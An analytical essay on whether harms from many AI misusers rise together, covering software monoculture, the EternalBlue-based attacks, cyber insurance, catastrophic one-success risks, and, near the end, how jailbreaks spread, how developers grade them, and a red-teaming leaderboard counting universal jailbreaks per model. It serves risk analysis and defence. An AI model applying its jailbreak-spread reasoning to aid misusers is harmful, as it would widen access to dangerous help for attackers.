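Acting lawfully also gives defenders advantages. They can raise money openly, hire staff, call on the police and inspect their own source code, and a software company that finds a flaw can fix it for all its customers. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) describes an argument by Drew Breunig about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. The more the UK's AI Security Institute spent on running the model, the better its results were. Breunig infers that securing a system now means spending more on finding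 its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

A large bank can outspend its attackers, but a school probably can't outspend a ransomware gang, and the bank's budget doesn't help the school. Defenders have more money in total, but many individual targets have less than their attackers. Some evidence of this comes from the security firm zkSecurity, which reports that exploits of smaller projects are rising exponentially, that total losses haven't fallen, and that most attackers adapt faster than most defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and small agencies. Buterin suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give even small targets a reason to protect themselves.

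Giving defenders first access could also help, if they use the time to repair systems that many people depend on. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release and gave selected defenders early use of it through Project Glasswing. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. The head start may also be shorter than it looks, because a company called Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models, according to Schneier (2026) in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*

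The cheapest way to protect thousands of small targets is to give them all the same defence. A school that can't afford a security team can still install a standard filter and accept automatic updates, which will make it safer in most years. But when the filter fails, every school using it will be exposed at the same time.

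## The case that shared software makes misuse harms move together

When a shared email filter fails, fraudsters who have never heard of one another all do better at the same time. The main argument for correlation is that although misusers have unrelated motives, their success also depends on the tools they use, the openings they find and the defences they face. A few companies supply much of the software behind all three.

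### Software monoculture

Computer security researchers made this argument long before today's chatbots. They borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest probably introduced the term to computer security in 1997.

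*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on Microsoft's dominance, makes the best-known version of this case. It cites an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. The Nimda and Slammer worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) had spread quickly because the next machine was very likely to run the same software. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but they don't help if one attack can reach all of them. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed diversifying, so that no operating system would run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

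They wrote that this cap would remove the monoculture risk, which seems too strong. Suppose a government has 1,000 computers, and each year there is a 10% chance that attackers find a flaw that disables every computer with a given operating system. If all the computers run one system, the chance of losing all of them in a year is 10%. If half run one system and half run another with unrelated flaws, the chance of losing all of them falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. The average loss is 100 computers a year either way.

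The report was controversial. A trade body that had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly published it, and Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after co-writing it, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). In 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its own code, so that copies would differ in ways that hinder a worm. Geer took this as vindication, but the change also suggests that diversity doesn't always require rival suppliers.

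Attackers who misuse AI for different aims all gain when somebody publishes a flaw in software that most of their targets run.

### Correlated victims and correlated misusers

Large reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) were wary of cyber risk long before the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001, and afterward they still feared that all their clients would claim at once, according to eWeek's *Insurance Rates Rising*. One underwriter had raised premiums that summer by up to 15% for clients that used certain Microsoft software. Reinsurers stopped covering cyber risk in the early 2000s for fear of a "cyber hurricane", according to Böhme, Laube and Riek's *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis* (2019). Few firms had made claims in the 1990s, which the industry took as a sign that risk was accumulating.

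*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes internal correlation, the tendency of computers within one firm to fail together, from global correlation, the tendency of separate firms to suffer losses together. Insider attacks have high internal and low global correlation, because a dishonest employee might damage every system at one company without affecting other companies. A worm that exploits a flaw in Windows can hit thousands of firms in a week, so its global correlation is high.

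High internal correlation makes a firm more likely to want insurance, because the firm could lose everything at once. High global correlation raises the premium, because the insurer has to hold enough money for a year in which many clients claim. According to *Monte Carlo methods to investigate how aggregated cyber insurance claims data impacts security investments* (Woods and Simpson, 2018), Böhme and Kataria concluded that insurance works best where internal correlation is high and global correlation is low. They also roughly estimated both correlations from honeynets, which are networks of decoy computers that record attacks.

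But their global correlation is between victims, so it can be high even if misusers are completely independent. If one gang hits a thousand firms in a night, there are a thousand correlated claims but only one successful misuser. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) also distinguishes between losses from a common vulnerability and losses from contagion, in which damage spreads from one network to the next. A common vulnerability can help many misusers at once, while contagion can make one misuser's attack enormous without helping any others.

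### Many decision-makers, one algorithm

Shared software can do harm without malfunctioning, as Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own private judgement or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's judgement. The firms hire in random order, each choosing the best remaining candidate on its list.

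If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With a private list, it would get its own first choice, unless the other firm had already hired that person. Write π₁ and π₂ for the values of the top two candidates on the private list, and σ₁ for the value of the candidate the other firm hired. If the two lists are equally accurate, the advantage of a private list to the second firm is

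average of (π₁ − π₂), counting only the cases where π₁ ≠ σ₁ and entering 0 for the rest.

Under many models of ranking errors, this advantage is positive. If the algorithm is accurate enough, its accuracy outweighs the advantage, and each firm does better by using it whatever the other does. But when the algorithm is only just accurate enough for that, both firms would do better if neither used it, because the firm that goes second benefits when its rival chooses from a less accurate list.

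This explains how defenders could end up with a monoculture without anyone making a mistake, since each bank acts sensibly in buying the best filter on the market. The loss in the model applies less well to banks, because it arises when two firms want the same person, and banks don't compete over which frauds to stop. Fraudsters do compete for victims, so if a shared tool sends them all to the same people, they will get in each other's way, and sharing might even reduce the total harm. The loss may also be modest in the original hiring setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on it in a similar market and concludes that it doesn't seem to pose a grave risk.

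Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often several systems all fail the same person, which is closer to correlated misuse. They divided the observed rate by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. Suppose three email filters each miss 10% of phishing emails. If their failures are unrelated, 0.1% of the emails will get past all three. If 2% do, the ratio is 20, and the three filters provide much less protection than they would if their failures were unrelated.

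In their first experiments, they trained models for different prediction tasks, such as whether somebody had a job or health insurance. They trained some sets of models on the same people's records and others on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records usually, but not always, failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Overall error rates were nearly identical under the two approaches, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

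Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. On tasks using photographs of faces, models trained from scratch on one dataset failed together more than models adapted from a shared base model, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted. Among the adapted models, those with an unchanged base failed together more than those with a fully retrained one. Two security products built on the same model might therefore have quite different weaknesses, depending on how their makers adapted it.

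Studies of newer language models have found strong correlations between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running on the same model. By the effective-number formula, ten such agents count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different suppliers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so using several suppliers helps less than one might expect.

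The same seems to be true of code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs by different models tended to fail the same tests, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent. As AI writes more of the world's software, products from unrelated companies may have similar flaws. But these figures measure wrong answers and failed tests rather than successful attacks, so none of them can be used as an estimate of the correlation between misusers.

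### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

Different attackers have exploited the same weakness before, without AI. The clearest example is EternalBlue, an exploit the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, an unidentified group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and at least three campaigns used it within eleven weeks.

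By 2 May, criminals were using EternalBlue to install Adylkuzz, a program that generates cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Adylkuzz then blocked the route it had used to get in so that competitors couldn't follow, which may have protected some computers from later attacks.

On 12 May, the WannaCry worm began encrypting files and demanding ransoms. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Estimates of worldwide losses ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. The security firm Symantec found that earlier versions of WannaCry, which lacked EternalBlue, had reached only a handful of organisations that spring. The attackers and their aims appear to have been the same, so this is good evidence that the exploit caused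 the wider spread.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the US and British governments, Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. It looked like ransomware but destroyed data, and it soon spread far beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the White House estimated total damage at more than $10 billion.

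| | Adylkuzz | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Cryptocurrency | Ransom | Damage to Ukraine |
| Means | EternalBlue | EternalBlue | EternalBlue, a related exploit and stolen passwords |
| Way in | Computers exposed to the internet | Computers exposed to the internet | A software update |
| Opening | Unpatched Windows | Unpatched Windows | Unpatched Windows, and patched computers that accepted the stolen passwords |

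The three groups had separate motives, and nobody has shown that they coordinated. They all used the same exploit against the same Windows flaw, and all benefited from slow patching. Somebody who saw WannaCry succeed could have inferred that many computers were still unpatched and that another attack had a good chance of working. But WannaCry also frightened many organisations into patching, which made later attacks harder. NotPetya still reached some patched computers by logging in with passwords stolen from computers it had already infected.

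Three campaigns are too few to establish how correlated the harms from a thousand misusers would be. Most of NotPetya's $10 billion in damage also came from contagion within that one attack, so it shows how far one misuser's harm can spread rather than how correlated different misusers' harms are. Still, the episode shows that a leak can raise unconnected attackers' chances of success at the same time, even when they have entirely different goals.

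### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers also learned from NotPetya that their existing exclusions might not protect them. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war, and New Jersey courts ruled for Merck. Some insurers have tried to settle the wording for AI in advance. In November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley were asking US regulators to let them limit claims arising from AI agents and chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025). WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

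These requests partly reflect a fear of correlated losses. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* warns that one AI failure could produce thousands of claims at once, because otherwise unrelated companies use the same models, cloud services and software for running agents. Insurers call this accumulation. The insurance data company Verisk has written standard exclusions for generative AI that any insurer can attach to a general liability policy, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. But two researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most did not address AI losses, as the trade journalist Martin Hinton reported in *RAND Read The Filings* (2026).

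A few of the scenarios that organisations have published involve misuse. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, lists automated attacks that make phishing, ransomware and data breaches more frequent and more severe. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL names four kinds of loss, including payment fraud with deepfakes and an outage at a critical AI provider. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes a grid in which the risk-modelling company CyberCube set six families of AI events against eleven types of policy, leaving the cells blank for each insurer to fill in. These scenarios identify ways losses could accumulate, but they don't quantify the correlation between misusers.

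The exclusions are weaker evidence about misuse than they appear. An insurer that refuses to cover a chatbot's bad advice is worried that one product will make the same mistake for thousands of customers, which is closer to the usual picture of misalignment than to many people committing fraud. The economist Martin Eling makes roughly this distinction in a study covered by Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He thinks that carefully written policies can cover cyberattacks that use AI, but that failures affecting many organisations at once are much harder to insure.

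Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) reports that cyber insurance rates fell for a fourth consecutive year, so prices don't suggest panic about cyberattacks either. According to Mican's *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, attacks that spread through networks to thousands of organisations are rare, and most cyber incidents produce small, frequent claims that insurers can pay from earnings. This supports the view that institutions can absorb ordinary misuse.

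Falling prices are weaker evidence about rare years of extreme losses, because competition can push prices down while a large shared risk remains. Hinton reported in *Swiss Re* (2026) that Swiss Re's research institute believes "extreme cyber accumulation" exceeds what private insurers can carry. Records of AI losses are also poor. According to Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, Allianz says that confirmed losses are still fairly low but that insurers often file them under other headings.

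### A shared cause is also a shared point of repair

The main reply to the case for correlation is that defenders can fix a shared weakness once for everybody. If a thousand misusers depend on the same flaw, one fix can take it away from all of them in an afternoon, whereas a thousand different methods would each need their own fix. For example, on the day the WannaCry worm appeared, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered the address. Copies that could reach it then stopped spreading, without each hospital having to act separately.

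But Microsoft's patch was already 59 days old when WannaCry struck and 105 days old when NotPetya did. Slammer had exploited a flaw whose patch was six months old. Geer and colleagues explained that patches go unused because many people don't know how to install them and operators of critical systems hesitate to change software that has to keep running. A released repair must therefore still take effect faster than the attacks spread and reach every copy of the thing that failed.

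Suppose a new flaw allows 100 extra thefts a week. A patch that reaches every target after two weeks limits the extra thefts to 200. If the patch reaches only 90% of targets, extra thefts continue at 10 a week for the other 50 weeks of the year, for a total of 700. Releasing that same patch after two days would prevent about 150 of those thefts, while reaching the last tenth of targets would prevent 500. These figures assume that misusers don't shift to the unpatched targets. If they do, extra thefts could continue at close to 100 a week.

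Stopping a worm requires protecting fewer computers, but protecting them sooner. If each infected computer would otherwise infect five others, protecting more than four in five computers at random will make the outbreak shrink. But if infections double every hour, one infected computer becomes about 1,000 in ten hours and about 130,000 in seventeen, so a repair that arrives seven hours late may come after most of the damage. Defenders also have less warning than they used to. Uddagiri writes in *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*, an article promoting a risk model that Moody's sells, that skilled attackers increasingly exploit flaws within hours of disclosure, partly because AI tools help them.

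Repair is hardest when the shared software is a tool that misusers already have. An unpatched computer mainly endangers its owner and the networks it connects to, but one surviving copy of a tool can supply every misuser again, because software is so easy to copy. The NSA couldn't take EternalBlue back, so defenders had to patch vulnerable computers one by one. An AI developer can block a jailbreak on its own servers, and police can seize a criminal service's machines, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

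The system that delivers software fixes can also become a shared cause of harm. NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through a software update, and companies that installed updates promptly were among the first it hit. An attacker who controlled a system that can patch every customer within an hour could infect them all just as quickly.

Defenders can learn more about what to repair when their defences differ. Woods and Simpson simulated an insurer with four clients who faced the same 25 possible threats. Sharing information about claims could save the clients money, because an attack on one revealed a weakness the others also had, but only if their defences also differed. With identical defences, an attacker would exploit the same gap in all four, and the insurer would learn of only one weakness from four attacks.

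## The case that independence is not the question that matters

The arguments for scattered misuse and for shared causes are both about the total harm from many successful acts of misuse. Some writers think this is the wrong thing to estimate. One argument is that certain attacks are so destructive that a single success would be a catastrophe. Another is that "misuse" covers such different actors that no general answer about independence could be very useful.

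### One success can be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that people could easily have made nuclear weapons from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, no government could remove all the glass and batteries from circulation, and he expects that extortionists, nihilists and people acting out of curiosity would have destroyed many cities.

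His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing and global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

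The danger in the nuclear example comes from what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and they don't need to coordinate or even know of one another.

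Suppose 10,000 people each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year. The chance that they all fail is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. With 100,000 such people, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%. A psychologist who assessed any one of them could still correctly conclude that this person would almost certainly never succeed.

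For a given average number of successes, at least one success is less likely when successes cluster than when they are independent. A planner who cares only about preventing the first success should therefore, if anything, hope that misusers are correlated.

Even when devastation requires many successful attacks, independence can make it more certain. One homemade bomb would not end civilisation, but Bostrom points out that the law of large numbers would almost guarantee hundreds of them. If 8,000 people each had an independent 5% chance of destroying a city, an average of 400 cities would be destroyed, with a standard deviation of about 19. Independence would keep the total near that average, which would be devastating.

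How easy attacks have to be before they would destroy civilisation depends on how much damage one attack does. Bostrom compares two technologies that each take five semi-skilled people a year of work. If the work produces one bulky nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if it produces a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation to be destroyed within a few years.

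### Motive and ability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, applies a similar argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). Somebody who could release a plague today is probably a highly trained biologist with a good career to lose, and such people rarely want to kill strangers. Those who do want to usually lack the skill and discipline. Amodei therefore suspects that motive and ability are negatively correlated, and he fears that AI will break this correlation by giving everyone expert help. This correlation is between two traits of the same person, so it is separate from ρ, the correlation between different misusers' successes.

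AI could greatly increase the number of people who have both the motive and the ability to cause harm. If one person in a million has the motive, one in 100,000 has the ability, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of people in the world with both is 0.08. If AI gave the ability to one person in ten, the expected number would be 800. If people with the motive are currently less likely than others to have the ability, the starting number would be smaller and the increase larger.

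Amodei writes that the motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". He thinks an attack probably would not happen as soon as one became widely possible, but that the risk becomes serious when added up over millions of people and a few years.

AI developers can build this reasoning into their models. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tells its model to imagine all the people who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response to the whole group. The model should decline some tasks that are so dangerous that even one user in a million who could use its help to harm others is too many, but it can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm, because they could do little harm.

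### When the chance is close to zero

The one-success argument applies only if each success is catastrophic, so it doesn't cover payroll fraud or most other crime. It also requires that p not be close to zero for everyone, but it doesn't establish how large p is. If p were one in ten million instead of one in 10,000, the same 10,000 people would have only a 0.1% chance of at least one success a year.

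Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. Whether that is alarming depends on how likely success was to begin with. If each of 10,000 people has a one in 10,000 chance of success per year, tripling that chance raises the yearly probability of at least one success from 63% to 95%. If each person's chance is one in ten million, tripling it raises that probability from 0.1% to 0.3%.

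One reason p could be very low is that people who could use AI for a biological attack may choose not to, which Amodei considers the best objection. The attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and could take months of patient work, which doesn't suit most disturbed people. He considers this weak protection, since motives can change and ideological terrorists are often patient. Both points seem right to me, so the plausible range for p is very wide.

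The astronomer Milan Ćirković gives another reason for a low p in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom. He thinks even the easiest kinds of mass destruction probably require a minimum number of people working together. The 10,000 individuals would then have to find one another first, and each approach to a possible partner could expose the plot. AI agents might weaken this protection by doing work that used to need accomplices.

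Uncertainty about p also reintroduces dependence, as it did for the planner in the earlier example. Suppose a planner thinks p is equally likely to be one in 10,000 or one in ten million, and that the same value applies to all 10,000 people. The chance of at least one success next year is about 32%. After one year without an attack, the planner should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 27%, and after five such years to less than 1%. But this only works if p stays the same, so a decade without attacks before models could help with them is little evidence about the decade after.

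The reason p is low matters too. Suppose one safeguard keeps p at one in ten million in nine years out of ten, but fails in the tenth, raising p to one in 10,000. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 6.4%, and nearly all of that comes from the years when the safeguard fails. So someone trying to prevent the first success would still want to know what misusers have in common.

### Can anything reduce the number of dangerous people?

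Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He guesses that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to destroy civilisation, would cut the risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, so he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving the group covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten. If the possibilities span three to six factors of ten, halving brings the group below the number needed in only 5–10% of cases.

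Bostrom therefore puts more weight on preventive policing. His most extreme example is a world where everyone wears a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, and AI passes anything suspicious to human officers. He accepts that such a system could make oppression more likely and doesn't claim that it would be desirable overall.

Ćirković objects that the residual is not a fixed set of people, because totalitarian rule radicalises a significant part of it. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family. Surveillance meant to stop dangerous people could then create more of them. His main evidence is a fictional example and a general literature on totalitarianism, so the size of the effect is unknown. If the effect is real, though, misusers' motives have a shared cause, and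 treating the 10,000 misusers in the calculation as independent is a simplification with respect to motives as well.

### Powerful actors are not a crowd

The second argument starts with who misuses AI. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks "misuse" refers to two different threats. In one, weak actors gain capabilities that help attackers more than defenders, as when terrorists use AI to design a biological weapon. In the other, people who are already powerful gain much more power over everyone else. A head of government might use AI to stage a coup against the country's institutions, or the head of an AI company might use it to become a dictator.

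The threats need different remedies. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or removing dangerous knowledge from its training data, can stop a terrorist who is an ordinary customer. These measures do much less against people who control the model, since they can authorise their own use of it. For that threat, Shlegeris favours transparency, which makes a small conspiracy harder to hide, and security against theft and insiders. He complains that AI companies present their work against terrorists as though it dealt with both threats.

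The thousand-misuser arithmetic hardly applies to the second threat, seizures of power. Amodei, who worries substantially more about these than about lone attackers, names the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies themselves. With so few actors, the harms couldn't average out even if they were independent, which they probably aren't. Bostrom describes rival states that each have a reason to strike first because each fears that the other will. A seizure of power can also prevent another, because whoever takes control of a country has an interest in stopping others from taking it.

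The danger can be easier to reduce when it comes from only a few actors. Bostrom notes that changing the attitudes of even a few powerful states could greatly reduce it, whereas with lone attackers, almost every would-be attacker would have to change.

Some people who could cause a catastrophe don't fit either of Shlegeris's categories. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. A company that rushes out a dangerous system without intending harm isn't misusing AI. If such recklessness is the main danger, counting malicious people will miss it. Companies would also make correlated decisions, because they face similar commercial pressure.

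### If misuse and misalignment converge

Richard Ngo goes further in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He argues that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to carry out harmful tasks on their own. Apart from that first instruction, the process might look the same as when a misaligned agent chooses the harmful task itself.

Ngo argues that the technical work overlaps for the same reason. Monitoring agents for misalignment requires many of the same tools as monitoring users for misuse. Detecting a model that behaves well until some input makes it pursue different aims is similar to detecting a model in which someone has planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour).

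For governance, Ngo thinks the type and size of the actor matter more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. People who worry about terrorists with biological weapons often want to restrict open-weight models. But Ngo says that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and will have advanced AI whether or not open-weight models are restricted. Someone who worries mainly about states might want more open-weight models, because other people could use them for defence. Ngo proposes replacing the distinction between human and AI control with the concept of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to gain power illegitimately.

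This is a reasonable way to decide what to monitor, but Ngo treats the first instruction as a minor difference. That instruction matters for correlation because it largely determines whether a thousand agents serve a thousand separate aims or only one. His proposed category also omits most fraudsters, who want money and have no plan to take power.

### One misuser with thousands of agents

Ngo's convergence argument is most convincing when one misuser directs many copies of one agent. The copies all serve the misuser's motive and share the model's errors and refusals, so their harms can be nearly as correlated as those of misaligned copies.

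When copies of a model all agree or all refuse together, this can help or hurt the misuser, depending on how many copies have to comply. Anthropic notes that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. If a coup needs 100 people, and each independently agrees with a probability of 95%, the chance that all of them agree is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it instead needs 100 copies of a model that all agree or all refuse together, with the same 95% chance of agreement, the chance that all of them agree is 95%.

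Suppose a misuser needs only one of 100 copies of a model to comply, perhaps to reveal a single dangerous fact, and each copy has a 1% chance of complying. If the copies' responses were independent, the misuser would get the answer about 63% of the time. If the copies all responded the same way, the chance would stay at 1%. Real cases lie between these extremes, because people influence one another and a model's answer can change with the wording of the request.

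Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one, or "perhaps many", of the hands that a seizure of power would need, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic makes the request. Reliable refusal would remove thousands of helpers at once, but a failure would supply them just as quickly. Leaders with enough access might also use a version of the model without this training. Amodei similarly worries that a handful of people might be able to operate a whole army of autonomous drones without anyone else's cooperation.

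### The small misusers who remain

Neither argument removes the need to estimate harm from ordinary misusers. A bank can't use Bostrom's reasoning to estimate how much fraud to expect, because no single theft would be a catastrophe. Shlegeris's first category still consists of many weak actors, most of whom will do limited damage. Calling a fraudster part of a coalition doesn't help the bank predict whether a thousand other fraudsters will succeed in the same month.

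The answer also affects how well institutions can prepare for the larger threats. A police force handling ten times the usual number of frauds has fewer investigators left to look for someone planning a massacre.

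## Can one jailbreak serve many misusers?

A jailbreak posted on a forum can reach thousands of strangers within a day. How far it makes their successes rise together depends on four of its properties:

- Breadth across tasks. A jailbreak that unlocks one particular request helps only the misusers who want that request answered.
- Reach across models. A jailbreak that works on one company's model does nothing for people who use another company's, unless they switch.
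- Ease of copying. Misusers have to be able to find the jailbreak and use it without the skill of the person who discovered it.
- Gain over tools already available. If misusers can get the same help elsewhere, the jailbreak won't change their chances of success, however many of them use it.

Moderate limits on several of these properties can together greatly reduce the number of misusers a jailbreak helps. In the earlier example, a jailbreak raised the chance of success for all thousand misusers from 1% to 9.1%, so a bad year had 91 successes instead of 10. Suppose the jailbreak covers only half of the tasks misusers want done, works only on the models that half of them use, and is simple enough for only half of them. If these limits are unrelated, it helps one misuser in eight, and a bad year has about 20 successes, which an institution able to handle 49 would cope with.

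### How developers grade jailbreaks

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft framework for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on four axes and combines the scores into a severity level from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a similar framework in November. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its ratings before then.

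| Property of a shared cause | Anthropic's axis | Frontier Model Forum's rating (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth across tasks | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| Reach across models | None | None |
| Ease of copying | Discoverability; ease of weaponisation | Ease of discovery; ease of deployment |
| Gain over available tools | Capability gain | Capability gain |

Both frameworks split ease of copying into two parts, because a jailbreak can be easy to find but hard to use, or the reverse. Under the Forum's proposal, a jailbreak gets the top rating for discovery if anyone can look it up, and the top rating for deployment if a novice can use it to run an automated attack. A jailbreak with both top ratings could spread to a thousand misusers in days. If one gang finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the gang might do great damage with it, but other misusers' chances of causing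 harm would stay the same.

Neither framework has an axis for how many models a jailbreak works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring scheme from a bug bounty programme for AI, gives 40% of the weight to the shares of vendors and models that a jailbreak affects. Anyone estimating how many misusers a jailbreak could help needs that information, though a company deciding how urgently to fix its own model may not.

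Capability gain matters most in both frameworks. Anthropic stops scoring if a jailbreak adds nothing to the tools attackers already have. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak's effect on the correlation between misusers' harms also depends on what other tools can do at the time.

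Both frameworks deal only with cyberattacks, so they don't apply to most of the fraudsters in the earlier examples. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters aren't designed to stop fraud that involves no malware, though separate filters cover some of what they leave out. A new jailbreak doesn't help a fraudster who can already get a persuasive email without one.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

The best public evidence on breadth and reach comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the security of AI models. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI). The researchers assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer combined the blocks at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one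 experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to test them) put together another 500.

Timm and colleagues ran all 1,500 attacks on each model in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for a model if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

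| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Many of the expert-guided attacks worked in three or more domains, whereas most of the successful random attacks worked in only one.

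Some of them must also have worked on more than one model. The two weaker models were tested with the same 500 expert-guided attacks, so at least 385 + 231 − 500 = 116 were universal jailbreaks for both, though perhaps in different domains. None was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test on 23 models, a single template similarly succeeded almost every time on some models and never on others.

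When a model has hundreds of working jailbreaks, misusers generally don't all gain or lose access to it when a single jailbreak appears or disappears. If SpaceXAI blocked one of the 385, misusers could switch to another, unless the same fix also stopped attacks built from similar parts.

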